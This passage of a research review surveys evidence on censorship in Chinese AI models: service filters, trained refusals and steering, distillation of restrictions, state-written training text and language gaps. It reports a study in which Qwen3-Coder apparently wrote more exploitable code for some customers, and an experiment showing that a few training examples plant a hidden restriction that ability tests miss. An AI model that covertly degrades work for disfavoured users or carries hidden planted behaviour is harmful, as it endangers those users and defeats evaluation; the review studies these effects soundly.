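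Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models for organisations, published a third study in October. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly for different customers. The service let users register, log in and store private text. Researchers then attacked the finished apps with standard methods, which is more reliable than asking another model to rate the code. They counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked.

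Apps for a US defence contractor were exploitable 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everybody's private text, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% of those for the neutral customer. Hirundo's statistical tests indicate that each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

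The study covers one model and one task, which Hirundo picked from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial. The gap might therefore be much smaller, or absent, in most programming work. Hirundo also compared the American contractor with a Chinese contractor in one case and a neutral customer in another, so it had some freedom to choose the more striking result. It also has a product to sell, a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder that, according to Luria, no longer has the three gaps. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of the study by 1 November 2026.

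The three studies make it plausible that some Chinese models write worse code for certain customers, but they don't establish how common or how large the effect is. All three studies come from companies that sell security or AI services, and they tested different models and customers and measured vulnerability differently. If the effect is real, an ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't detect it, because such tests rarely mention Tibet or a defence contractor. The effect would also depend on the customer named in the prompt, so it could affect programmers in any country.

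In one further comparison, Hirundo's modified model still wrote less secure code for the American contractor than for the neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation, so part of the original gap between the two customers may have arisen because the contractor worked in defence rather than because it was American.

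## Filters around hosted chatbots

Several of the tests described so far could not show whether the model or a service filter withheld an answer. This distinction matters for premise 4 because a company can limit a filter to users in one country much more easily than it can limit a trained refusal.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues investigated the filters of five Chinese chatbots by comparing the data each service sent to the user's computer with what the user saw on the page. They presented the study in February 2026, but their data are from March 2025, and these services change often.

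### From prompt to answer

When someone types a prompt into a chatbot's web page, the page sends it to the company's server. If web search is on, the service may write search terms, look them up and give the results to the model along with the prompt. The server then sends the model's answer to the page in small pieces. Ablove and colleagues found blocking at four points in this process.

| Point of blocking | What has happened by then | Services that blocked there |
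|---|---|---|
| Input | The service has received the prompt | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao, Baidu-Chat (once) |
| Before search | The service has drafted search terms | Baidu-Chat |
| After search | The service has found web pages and sent the links to the user's computer | DeepSeek, Kimi, Baidu-Chat |
| Output | The model has written part or all of an answer | All five |

Baidu-Chat is less unusual than it appears in the table. Its search terms repeated the user's question, so blocking before the search has much the same effect as an input filter.

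These companies need to filter answers as well as questions, because a harmless question can lead to an answer about a restricted subject. One test question was about sources of tension between the United States and China. Baidu-Chat's answers mentioned territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and the service blocked the answers in at least four of five runs in each language.

Web search may make such answers more likely. The services' search results included sites that people in mainland China can't normally open, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. Leaving aside prompts it blocked on input, Kimi blocked 33% of attempts in which it completed a search and 9% of those in which it didn't search. Foreign reporting may have led the model to write about restricted subjects, or Kimi may have searched more often when the question was sensitive anyway. (The researchers report an even larger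 difference for DeepSeek, but those percentages imply more blocks than the 230 they counted for DeepSeek in total.)

### Why an answer can vanish

Chatbots usually show text as the model writes it, so that users don't have to look at an empty page until the whole answer has been written and checked. As a result, the beginning of an answer may already be on the screen when an output filter detects a forbidden name. The server then sends an error code, and the page replaces the text with a refusal or a warning.

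DeepSeek and Qwen sent the user's computer, on average, almost a complete answer's length of text before a block. Kimi tended to stop earlier. Baidu-Chat's server sent the entire answer, but the page displayed only a fragment, sometimes just a word or two.

Qwen's response to the question "Who is the leader of China?" shows the whole sequence. The input filter let the question through. The model wrote that Xi Jinping is the leader and president, and that his position in the Communist Party gives him significant influence. The full answer reached the user's computer, but the page then displayed an error about connecting to the model and a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

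The hidden answer was correct and contained no criticism, so Xi's name alone may have triggered the filter. DeepSeek also blocked its answers to this question in at least four of five runs in each language. The companies probably chose to give no answer about Xi rather than risk a wrong or disrespectful one. They can't have been trying to keep his position secret, since Chinese state media report on him constantly.

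Researchers can also learn about the model from an output block. In this run, Qwen's model named China's leader, and only the filter kept the answer from the user. When a service blocks the prompt instead, researchers can't tell what the model would have written.

### How often the services blocked

Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 questions with three experts on Chinese information controls, each in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). A program typed the questions into each service's web page at roughly human speed, starting a new chat every time. The researchers ran the full set five times with web search on, for 1,200 attempts per service. They worked from outside mainland China, so these filters also affected users abroad. A smaller check in three other places found similar input blocking.

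The table shows the share of questions each service blocked at least once in five runs. The last column gives the share of individual attempts each service blocked, calculated from the study's counts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | 42% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | 19% |
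| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | about 19% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% | under 6% |

Like Pan and Xu, the researchers chose questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship, so the differences between companies are more informative than the rates. Baidu-Chat blocked at least ten times as many questions as Doubao in every language, although both companies faced the same rules. One might expect such a difference when the state delegates censorship to companies.

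The services blocked slightly more in Chinese than in English, but the difference within each service was small compared with the differences between services.

### Consistent on input, erratic on output

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were almost perfectly consistent on input. If one of them blocked a question at this stage, it generally did so in all five runs. Qwen, for instance, blocked 33 questions on input a total of 165 times, exactly five times each. (These counts treat each language version as a separate question.)

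Output blocking was much less predictable. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them. The researchers' breakdown by service adds up to 32, not 29, but either number is less than a tenth of the total.

The output filters may still have worked properly, because a filter can apply its rule perfectly and give inconsistent results. An input filter checks the same question in every run, whereas an output filter checks a new answer each time, and the wording varies. Suppose a filter blocks every answer that mentions a certain name, and the model mentions it in 40% of its answers. Over five runs, the chance that every answer is blocked is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, while the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

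A researcher who asked this question once would have a 40% chance of finding a block, but after asking it five times would almost certainly list it as blocked. For Baidu-Chat, the share of questions blocked at least once is nearly twice the share of attempts blocked. Two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same service just because one repeated its questions more often.

The input filters also blocked different questions depending on the language. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. In both scripts, these three and Kimi blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered them in full in Chinese.

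Companies may keep a separate list of forbidden terms for each language, which would explain these differences. If they do, an evaluator who tested only in English could estimate fairly well how much is blocked in Chinese but be wrong about which subjects are blocked.

### What Doubao's low rate means

A service has no need to block an answer if the model has already avoided the subject, so Doubao may not be the least restricted of the five even though it blocked so few questions. Suppose one model answers all of 100 sensitive prompts frankly and a filter blocks 60 of the answers. Another model refuses the same 60 prompts, so its filter never has to act. Users of both services get 40 answers, although the filter rates are 60% and zero.

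Ablove and colleagues did find refusals by Doubao's model itself, but only 11, or about 1% of attempts. Even with these included, Doubao withheld answers less often than the other services. It is unclear whether the remaining answers were frank, because the researchers looked at steering only in passing. In one example, they asked Qwen why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang. In one of five runs in simplified Chinese, the model called the dismissal a routine change of personnel, and no filter intervened. The researchers would have counted any such answers from Doubao as unblocked.

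Later evidence suggests that Doubao has substantial restrictions. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, it was one of four Chinese models that together refused most English requests for help with political activity in China. The version may have changed by then, and requests for help with a petition differ from questions about history. Still, a 4% filter rate is not enough to conclude that a service answers freely.

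It is often unclear from the page whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. When DeepSeek blocked a prompt on input, it displayed a short refusal without any warning. Doubao displayed its filter's refusal as a normal answer, with a brief pop-up suggesting a change of subject. A researcher who saved only the text on the page could easily mistake either one for a trained refusal and wrongly expect a downloaded copy of the model to produce it.

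### Filters in 2026

At least one of these services was still removing answers in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes asking nine models six questions about feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese, on the night of 17 November. When asked in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts, DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began a summary that included the Chinese regulator's campaigns against "extreme feminism". A refusal then replaced all of this on the screen: "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

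*DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported a message with almost identical wording in January 2025, when the chatbot deleted its own text about the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek has replaced its models since then but seems to have kept this part of the service. AIthropology Lab saw text disappear only twice that night, so its test shows that the practice continues but not how common it is.

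Filters can also block a non-political task because the prompt includes a document that mentions a restricted subject. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models through their APIs on a game in which one copy of a model had to identify a Wikipedia paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. The longest prompts contained 1,024 randomly chosen paragraphs. Z.ai, which runs GLM-5.3, rejected all of these prompts, and Moonshot, which runs Kimi K3, rejected most.

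Potash searched for the cause by repeatedly splitting the set of paragraphs and resubmitting the parts. Three paragraphs triggered Moonshot's filter: those from articles on a class of Taiwanese frigates; Luo Longji, an intellectual purged in the 1950s; and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The paragraph on Cheng also triggered Z.ai's filter. It mentions an accusation that he solicited prostitutes, which he denies, so the filter may have reacted to sexual content instead of politics. The paragraph passed after Potash removed the sentence containing the accusation, but that sentence also described the detention, so the test didn't show which of the two had triggered the filter.

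Long prompts are much more likely to trigger the filter. At a rate of three paragraphs in 1,024, a prompt with 100 random paragraphs would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one that triggers the filter. The service rejects the whole prompt without identifying the paragraph responsible, so many users would probably assume that the service was broken.

Moonshot's input filter was also less consistent than the ones in the 2025 study. It accepted one prompt twice, then rejected it ten times in a row, and it let one of eight games with 1,024 paragraphs run to the end. Either Moonshot changed the filter in the meantime or something in it varies between requests.

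Business documents can cause the same problem. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a test of models on questions about companies' annual reports. For all three DeepSeek models in the test, DeepSeek's filter rejected the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Moonshot both blocked questions about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business.

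Moonshot's own API also rejected six questions about Nintendo, apparently in error, since Nintendo's report contains nothing obviously sensitive. Moonshot rejected 20 questions in total. Its model answered all 20 when the researchers sent the same requests through an intermediary, so the rejections can't have come from the model.

Blocking was very rare in this kind of work. The stored results for eight Chinese models contain 18 rejections, not counting Moonshot's 20, in 23,736 attempts (0.08%). The rate for the companies' own services could be higher, because the researchers reached some models only through intermediaries. But even a rate several times higher would be tiny compared with the rates for questions that researchers choose for their sensitivity.

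### Comparison with Weibo's filters

The chatbots' filters resemble Weibo's. An input filter works like the keyword lists that stopped Weibo posts before publication, and an output filter works like the staff and software that deleted posts afterwards. Both systems depend on lists of subjects that the public can't see. CEIAS notes that AI companies don't publish the keyword lists they have to keep, but that they probably include the names of leaders and events such as Tiananmen.

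Researchers have detected censorship on Weibo and in hosted chatbots in similar ways. Weibo's API returned "permission denied" for censored posts, and some of the chatbots send a special code when a filter intervenes, although the page may not show the code to the user.

Chatbot filters remove text much faster than Weibo removed posts. For *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), Zhu, Phipps and colleagues checked the posts of about 3,500 Weibo users every minute in the summer of 2012, choosing users who often wrote about sensitive subjects. Of the posts that Weibo's system removed, nearly 30% disappeared within half an hour and more than 90% within a day. Other users could read and repost them in the meantime. A chatbot's output filter acts while the model is still writing, and only the person who asked the question can see the text before it disappears.

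Weibo also had to remove copies and old posts. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) reports that when Weibo removed a post that users had shared, it usually deleted the reposts within minutes of each other. Sometimes it removed older posts containing a particular word, such as an insulting name for China. A chatbot company has less to clean up, since each answer goes to one user. When it adds a word to its filter, the change can affect every new conversation immediately.

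Another difference is that Weibo's censorship could lead users to censor themselves, whereas an output filter hides answers only after the model has written them. If the company switched off the filter for users in another country, they would see those answers at once, but ending deletion on Weibo would not have recovered what users had been afraid to post.

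## Restrictions that stay in the weights

A downloaded copy of a Chinese model does not include the developer's service filter, but it keeps any restrictions the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues note that these restrictions can pass into versions that other companies train further. They contrast this with earlier censorship, which stopped at the border because a government could give orders only to domestic companies.

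A model can acquire restrictions because its developer trains it to refuse questions or steer its answers, or because it learns from text that censors and state media have shaped. The second way requires no decision by the developer, and it affects American models too.

### DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's filter

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that normally writes out its working before it answers. They gathered questions about subjects that China censors, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, and dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. Without this step, they might have mistaken ordinary safety refusals for political ones. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had declined about 83% of the questions in an older collection on topics sensitive in China, many of them requests for something dangerous.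 The researchers then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030.

When R1 censored a question, it skipped its reasoning. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused. For example, when asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it declared that Taiwan has always been part of China and gave no history of the movement.

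R1 censored all of these English questions, but only because the researchers selected questions that it censored. In a more informative test, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 of the subjects. The rate was unusually low for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, but R1 still censored two thirds of those questions.

The researchers also translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Comparing these rates with English would be unfair, because the selection guaranteed the English result. But the selection affected the other three languages equally, so R1 seems to have been more restricted in Chinese than in Farsi, unless poor translations made some of the Farsi questions less recognisable.

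The restriction also depended on the task. R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A company that uses a downloaded copy to translate news might never notice the restriction, but one that lets customers ask questions probably would.

### Copies and relatives of R1

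DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Naseh and colleagues asked these and two other Chinese models the same 10,030 English questions.

| Model | Share of questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model that DeepSeek used in making R1 | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
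| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

The table exaggerates the contrast because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored, and any other model would look less restricted on them. Still, DeepSeek-V3 ran on Microsoft's servers, so DeepSeek's own filter can't explain the 13.4%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was much stricter on its official chat page than when downloaded, so most of the censorship on that page apparently came from Alibaba's filter.

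The distilled models may have inherited so little because their training examples contained few political answers. To test whether restrictions could pass to a student model, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, 2.9% of the total, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science changed little. With ten censored answers, the rate was 82%, and it rose to 98.5% when the researchers replaced those ten with one standard refusal.

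A developer could therefore easily add such a restriction, and ability tests wouldn't reveal it. The experiment makes Aleph Alpha's explanation for the Party line in an Nvidia model more plausible. Records from Chinese models were a tiny share of that model's training data, but there were more than a hundred times as many as the experiment used. It is unclear how many concerned politics.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a newer test, in which the American company CTGT trained a student model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas CTGT's model described "internment-type facilities". Across 152 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair about China and the other not, the student did not pick up its teacher's censorship. But CTGT studied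 only one teacher and one student, and it built the student for financial reasoning, so the training examples may again have contained little politics.

### Recognising a subject and acting on it

A model can recognise a sensitive question and still answer it frankly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detection, which is whether the model's internal numbers mark a subject as sensitive, from routing, which is how the model has been trained to respond. The response may be a refusal, a steered answer or a factual one. Frank tested eight small Chinese open-weight models and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

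As a model processes a prompt, it represents the prompt as a list of numbers, 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Frank trained a simple classifier to separate the lists for 24 sensitive prompts from those for 24 others, and it made no mistakes. But with so many numbers and so few prompts, a classifier can separate any two groups. The classifier did equally well on food and technology, and even on prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

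A better test is to train the classifier on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. At the best stage of processing, it was right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models Frank tested this way. In a similar test with shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. Each model therefore represents different sensitive subjects in a similar way, although the comparison prompts were about other topics, so the classifier may partly have detected China rather than sensitivity. The classifier also scored 99% on Phi-4-mini, so a high score doesn't show that a model's developer censored it.

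The models' answers in Chinese differed much more. Human raters judged 32 answers from each of four models. They found that Qwen2.5-7B followed the official line in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek's model in 78%. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B never followed it, and they rated 88% of its answers accurate. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question. All four models had passed the recognition test, so the differences probably come from how training taught them to answer sensitive questions, or from the facts and phrases they had learned in Chinese.

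Frank also tried to switch off the response to sensitive subjects by changing the models' internal numbers. If *h* is the list for a prompt and *v* is the average difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts, scaled to length 1, the new list is

*h′ = h − α(h·v)v.*

For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the sensitive part, and setting α to 2 gives (−3, 4), which reverses it. Frank's main series of tests used values from 2 to 20, so it reversed the signal rather than just removing it.

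According to Frank, this stopped the censorship in all four models tested, and three of them then answered accurately. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, gave confused answers and sometimes described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Human ratings showed a smaller change, with accurate answers rising from 15 to 17 and evasive ones falling from six to four in a combined sample of 32. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a separate routing step than the contrast between models that recognise the same subjects but answer very differently.

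### The same questions in two languages

Frank reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered when asked the same questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the steering, excluding refusals, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official line).

| Model | Developer | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Steering in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
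| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

The two exceptions are apparently the Qwen3.5 models, which steered their answers in both languages. The description "answered factually in English" fits the first four models best, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused some questions even in English. GLM-Z1 is the clearest case. It answered all 32 English questions in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

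There were only 16 Chinese questions, so 18.8% is three refusals (four for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini in another of Frank's tables). All the Chinese questions were accusatory or provocative, while half the English ones were milder. Harsher wording can't explain the results for the first four models, which refused none of the English questions, harsh or mild, but it may have raised the rate for Qwen3-8B.

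Frank's own results show that a small sample can mislead. In a separate screening of 46 models, Frank compared questions about China with matched questions about Western events. The gap in censorship for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points with eight pairs of questions but only nine points with 32 pairs. Only four models in the larger sample had gaps above 20 points, and one of them, Amazon's Nova, was American.

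The DeepSeek model in the table is one of six that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in it, but they tested the distilled models only in English. Its steering in Chinese may have come from the Qwen model DeepSeek built it on rather than from R1, since Frank's raters found that Qwen2.5-7B steered even more. An English test of a distilled model can therefore miss restrictions in Chinese, whether they came from the base model or the model it was distilled from.

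Among the Qwen models, refusals in Chinese rose from one in 16 in the September 2024 version to four in 16 in April 2025, then fell to none in February 2026. Steering increased throughout. Gemini's steering scores are probably somewhat too high, because in another sample a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 "evasive" labels it gave. But human ratings of Qwen2.5-7B also showed heavy steering, and Gemini's scores for answers about comparable Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, were about 1. The drop in refusals therefore doesn't mean that Qwen had become freer by 2026.

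Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger open-weight model from November 2025, shows a similar difference between languages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Two people in Madrid using the same copy of Kimi, one in Spanish and one in Chinese, could therefore get quite different answers.

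### From censored platforms to training text

Censorship of platforms can also affect AI models directly by leaving gaps in the text they learn from, so Weibo and AI models may be causally linked as well as comparable. The training text of a model that learned from Weibo posts from 2012 would have included much about singers and little about village protests, whether because censors deleted posts about the protests, users were afraid to write them, or few people were interested.

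*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a state can shape training text by removing critical writing or by filling the web with its own. The paper measures only the second. It is unknown how much Weibo's deletions changed any particular model, or how much of Weibo's text developers used.

The researchers looked for state-written text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that the Party's Publicity Department had scripted and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying.

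About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the official wording had therefore spread to other sites, and a developer couldn't remove it just by excluding state media.

The matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copied wording from state media but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers counted copied wording from both, the ratio was about 12 to one.

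Unlike CulturaX, the training data of most commercial models isn't public, so Waight and colleagues gave five American models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This suggests that the models had probably seen the state phrases in training.

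*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, reports higher rates for newer models. But the researchers gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer completions, so these changes may account for part of the increase.

### Training a model on state-written news

A model could have learned state-written phrases without becoming more favourable to the Chinese government. To test whether training on state-written text makes a model more favourable, Waight and colleagues further trained versions of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, news on similar subjects that the state controlled but hadn't scripted, or ordinary Chinese web text without the matching documents. They then trained each version to follow instructions in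 English and asked it 144 political questions about China.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Chinese text in general therefore explains part of the shift, and official scripting adds to it.

The longest training used 64,000 documents. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web text answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Scripted news also shifted answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

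The researchers could control the text the model was trained on, so the experiment is good evidence that state-written text can cause such a shift. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama was trained on the Chinese documents last, and what a model learns last tends to influence it most. Commercial developers mix such text with far more material of other kinds. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

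### American models in Chinese

If state-written text influences commercial models, they should favour the Chinese government more when asked in Chinese, because a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer from each pair. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, close to the 50% expected by chance.

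Another model judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favorable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures show how often that answer was more favorable, not by how much. The models showed no clear preference of this kind for the British or US governments, so they weren't simply more polite in Chinese. The pattern also held for 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese.

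Other countries fit the same explanation. The researchers chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, so that one state's media could dominate the text in that language. If a country had little press freedom, models tended to favour its government more in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the researchers found no such pattern when they asked about China and the United States in the same languages, which makes it less likely that these languages lead models to favour governments in general.

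The newer models behave similarly. *Model Audit* reports that all nine models it covers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* finds that the relationship with press freedom also holds in newer models. Both papers exclude questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the country comparison, so its results there cover only the questions it answered.

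### Why a language gap is not proof of an order

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are kinder to the Communist Party when they answer in Chinese, though no one has shown that a Chinese regulator told either company to make them so. A similar difference between languages in a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that its developer was following orders. The developer may have trained the model to favor the Party in Chinese, or the model may have learned the official line from the same web pages as the American models.

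The difference between languages may come from the sources a chatbot searches rather than from its weights. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, most of them American, on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and found that Mandarin speakers were more likely to encounter the claims. It attributes this to the Mandarin-language sources the chatbots rely on. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, those sources can affect its answer even if the model was never trained on them.

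A small gap between languages can also mislead, because a model may favour China in both. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers won only 59% of the comparisons with its English ones, but the English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each combination of model and language a strength. If two combinations have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their comparisons.

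Suppose a model has a strength of 40 in English and 58 in Chinese, and the average entry has a strength of 1. Its Chinese answers would be more favourable to China than its English ones 59% of the time (58/98), but even its English answers would be more favourable than the average entry's 98% of the time (40/41). A second model with strengths of 1 in English and 4 in Chinese would have a much larger language gap, 80% (4/5), but would favour China far less in both languages. These strengths are invented, but DeepSeek V4 Pro resembles the first model. According to *Model Audit*, its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model.

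American models can also refuse English-language political requests about China. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of those about five freer countries. The researchers sent every request from Australia, so the user's location can't explain the difference.

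Individual models varied widely around this average. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, produced every flyer against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, once explaining that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

The evidence of a deliberate restriction is stronger when a model gives a stock statement or refusal that other developers' models don't give to the same question in the same language. R1's answers largely fit this description, since Naseh and colleagues removed questions that American models flagged as harmful and R1 answered the rest without its usual reasoning. DeepSeek probably trained R1 to respond this way, but that doesn't show whether a regulator asked for those particular answers, because delegated censorship leaves the details to the company.

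## Whether answers change with the user's country, account or interface

Premise 4 is that content restrictions change a model's behaviour in some countries and not in others. Researchers can test this by sending the same prompts from several countries, as Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) did from 12 countries in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They conclude in their conference slides that the user's location had a small effect, the language of the prompt had a large one, and the subject and choice of model had the largest.

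### The same questions from 12 countries

The researchers collected 1,118 questions and statements that seemed likely to make a model cautious, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and unsafe subjects such as bomb-making. They translated these prompts into 13 languages, tested 15 models on a sample of them, and gathered over 700,000 replies. They used VPNs to make requests appear to come from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Germany, the United States and six other countries.

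The researchers queried only eight models from different countries, and DeepSeek-V3 was the only Chinese one. They left out the others because they ran them on their own servers, and a downloaded model has no information about a user's location unless the prompt includes it. When the researchers added a location to prompts for Qwen 2.5, its answers didn't change significantly.

The study counts refusals as "hard moderation", and evasion, heavy disclaimers, missing information and false statements as "soft moderation". Soft moderation therefore includes steering but is much broader. For example, the researchers counted a Gemini reply as soft moderation when it disagreed with a claim that gay people are a burden on society. Most of what they measured is therefore ordinary caution about harmful content, which can occur without any state requiring it.

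| What differs | Lower moderation rate | Higher moderation rate | Gap in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Average of all locations, 29.8% | Russia, 33.0% | 3.2 | 11% |
| Language | Portuguese, 22.4% | Zulu, 33.8% | 11.4 | 51% |
| Model | GPT-4.1, 20.6% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 38.4% | 17.8 | 86% |
| Subject | Religion, 13.3% | Generally unsafe subjects, 70.0% | 56.7 | 426% |

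The location row understates the range because it compares the highest rate with the average, while the other rows compare the highest with the lowest. But Lipphardt and colleagues put Russia 2.37 standard deviations above the average, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points between locations.

The abstract gives a much larger figure, relative differences of "up to 60% across locations". Its example is soft moderation rates of 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu. Each rate is an average over all the locations, so the example doesn't measure the effect of the user's location.

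### Different models in different places

Even the small difference for Russia may reflect which models answered there rather than a change in any model's behavior. All eight models answered queries from eight of the countries, but only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 answered queries from Russia. Only DeepSeek and two Gemini models answered queries from China, and only DeepSeek answered queries from Cuba and Iran.

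Claude had the highest moderation rate of all the models, and the model with the lowest rate was one of the OpenAI models missing from Russia. If Claude moderated 38.4% of replies in every country and GPT-4.1 moderated 20.6%, their average would still be higher in a country with only Claude (38.4%) than in a country with both (29.5%).

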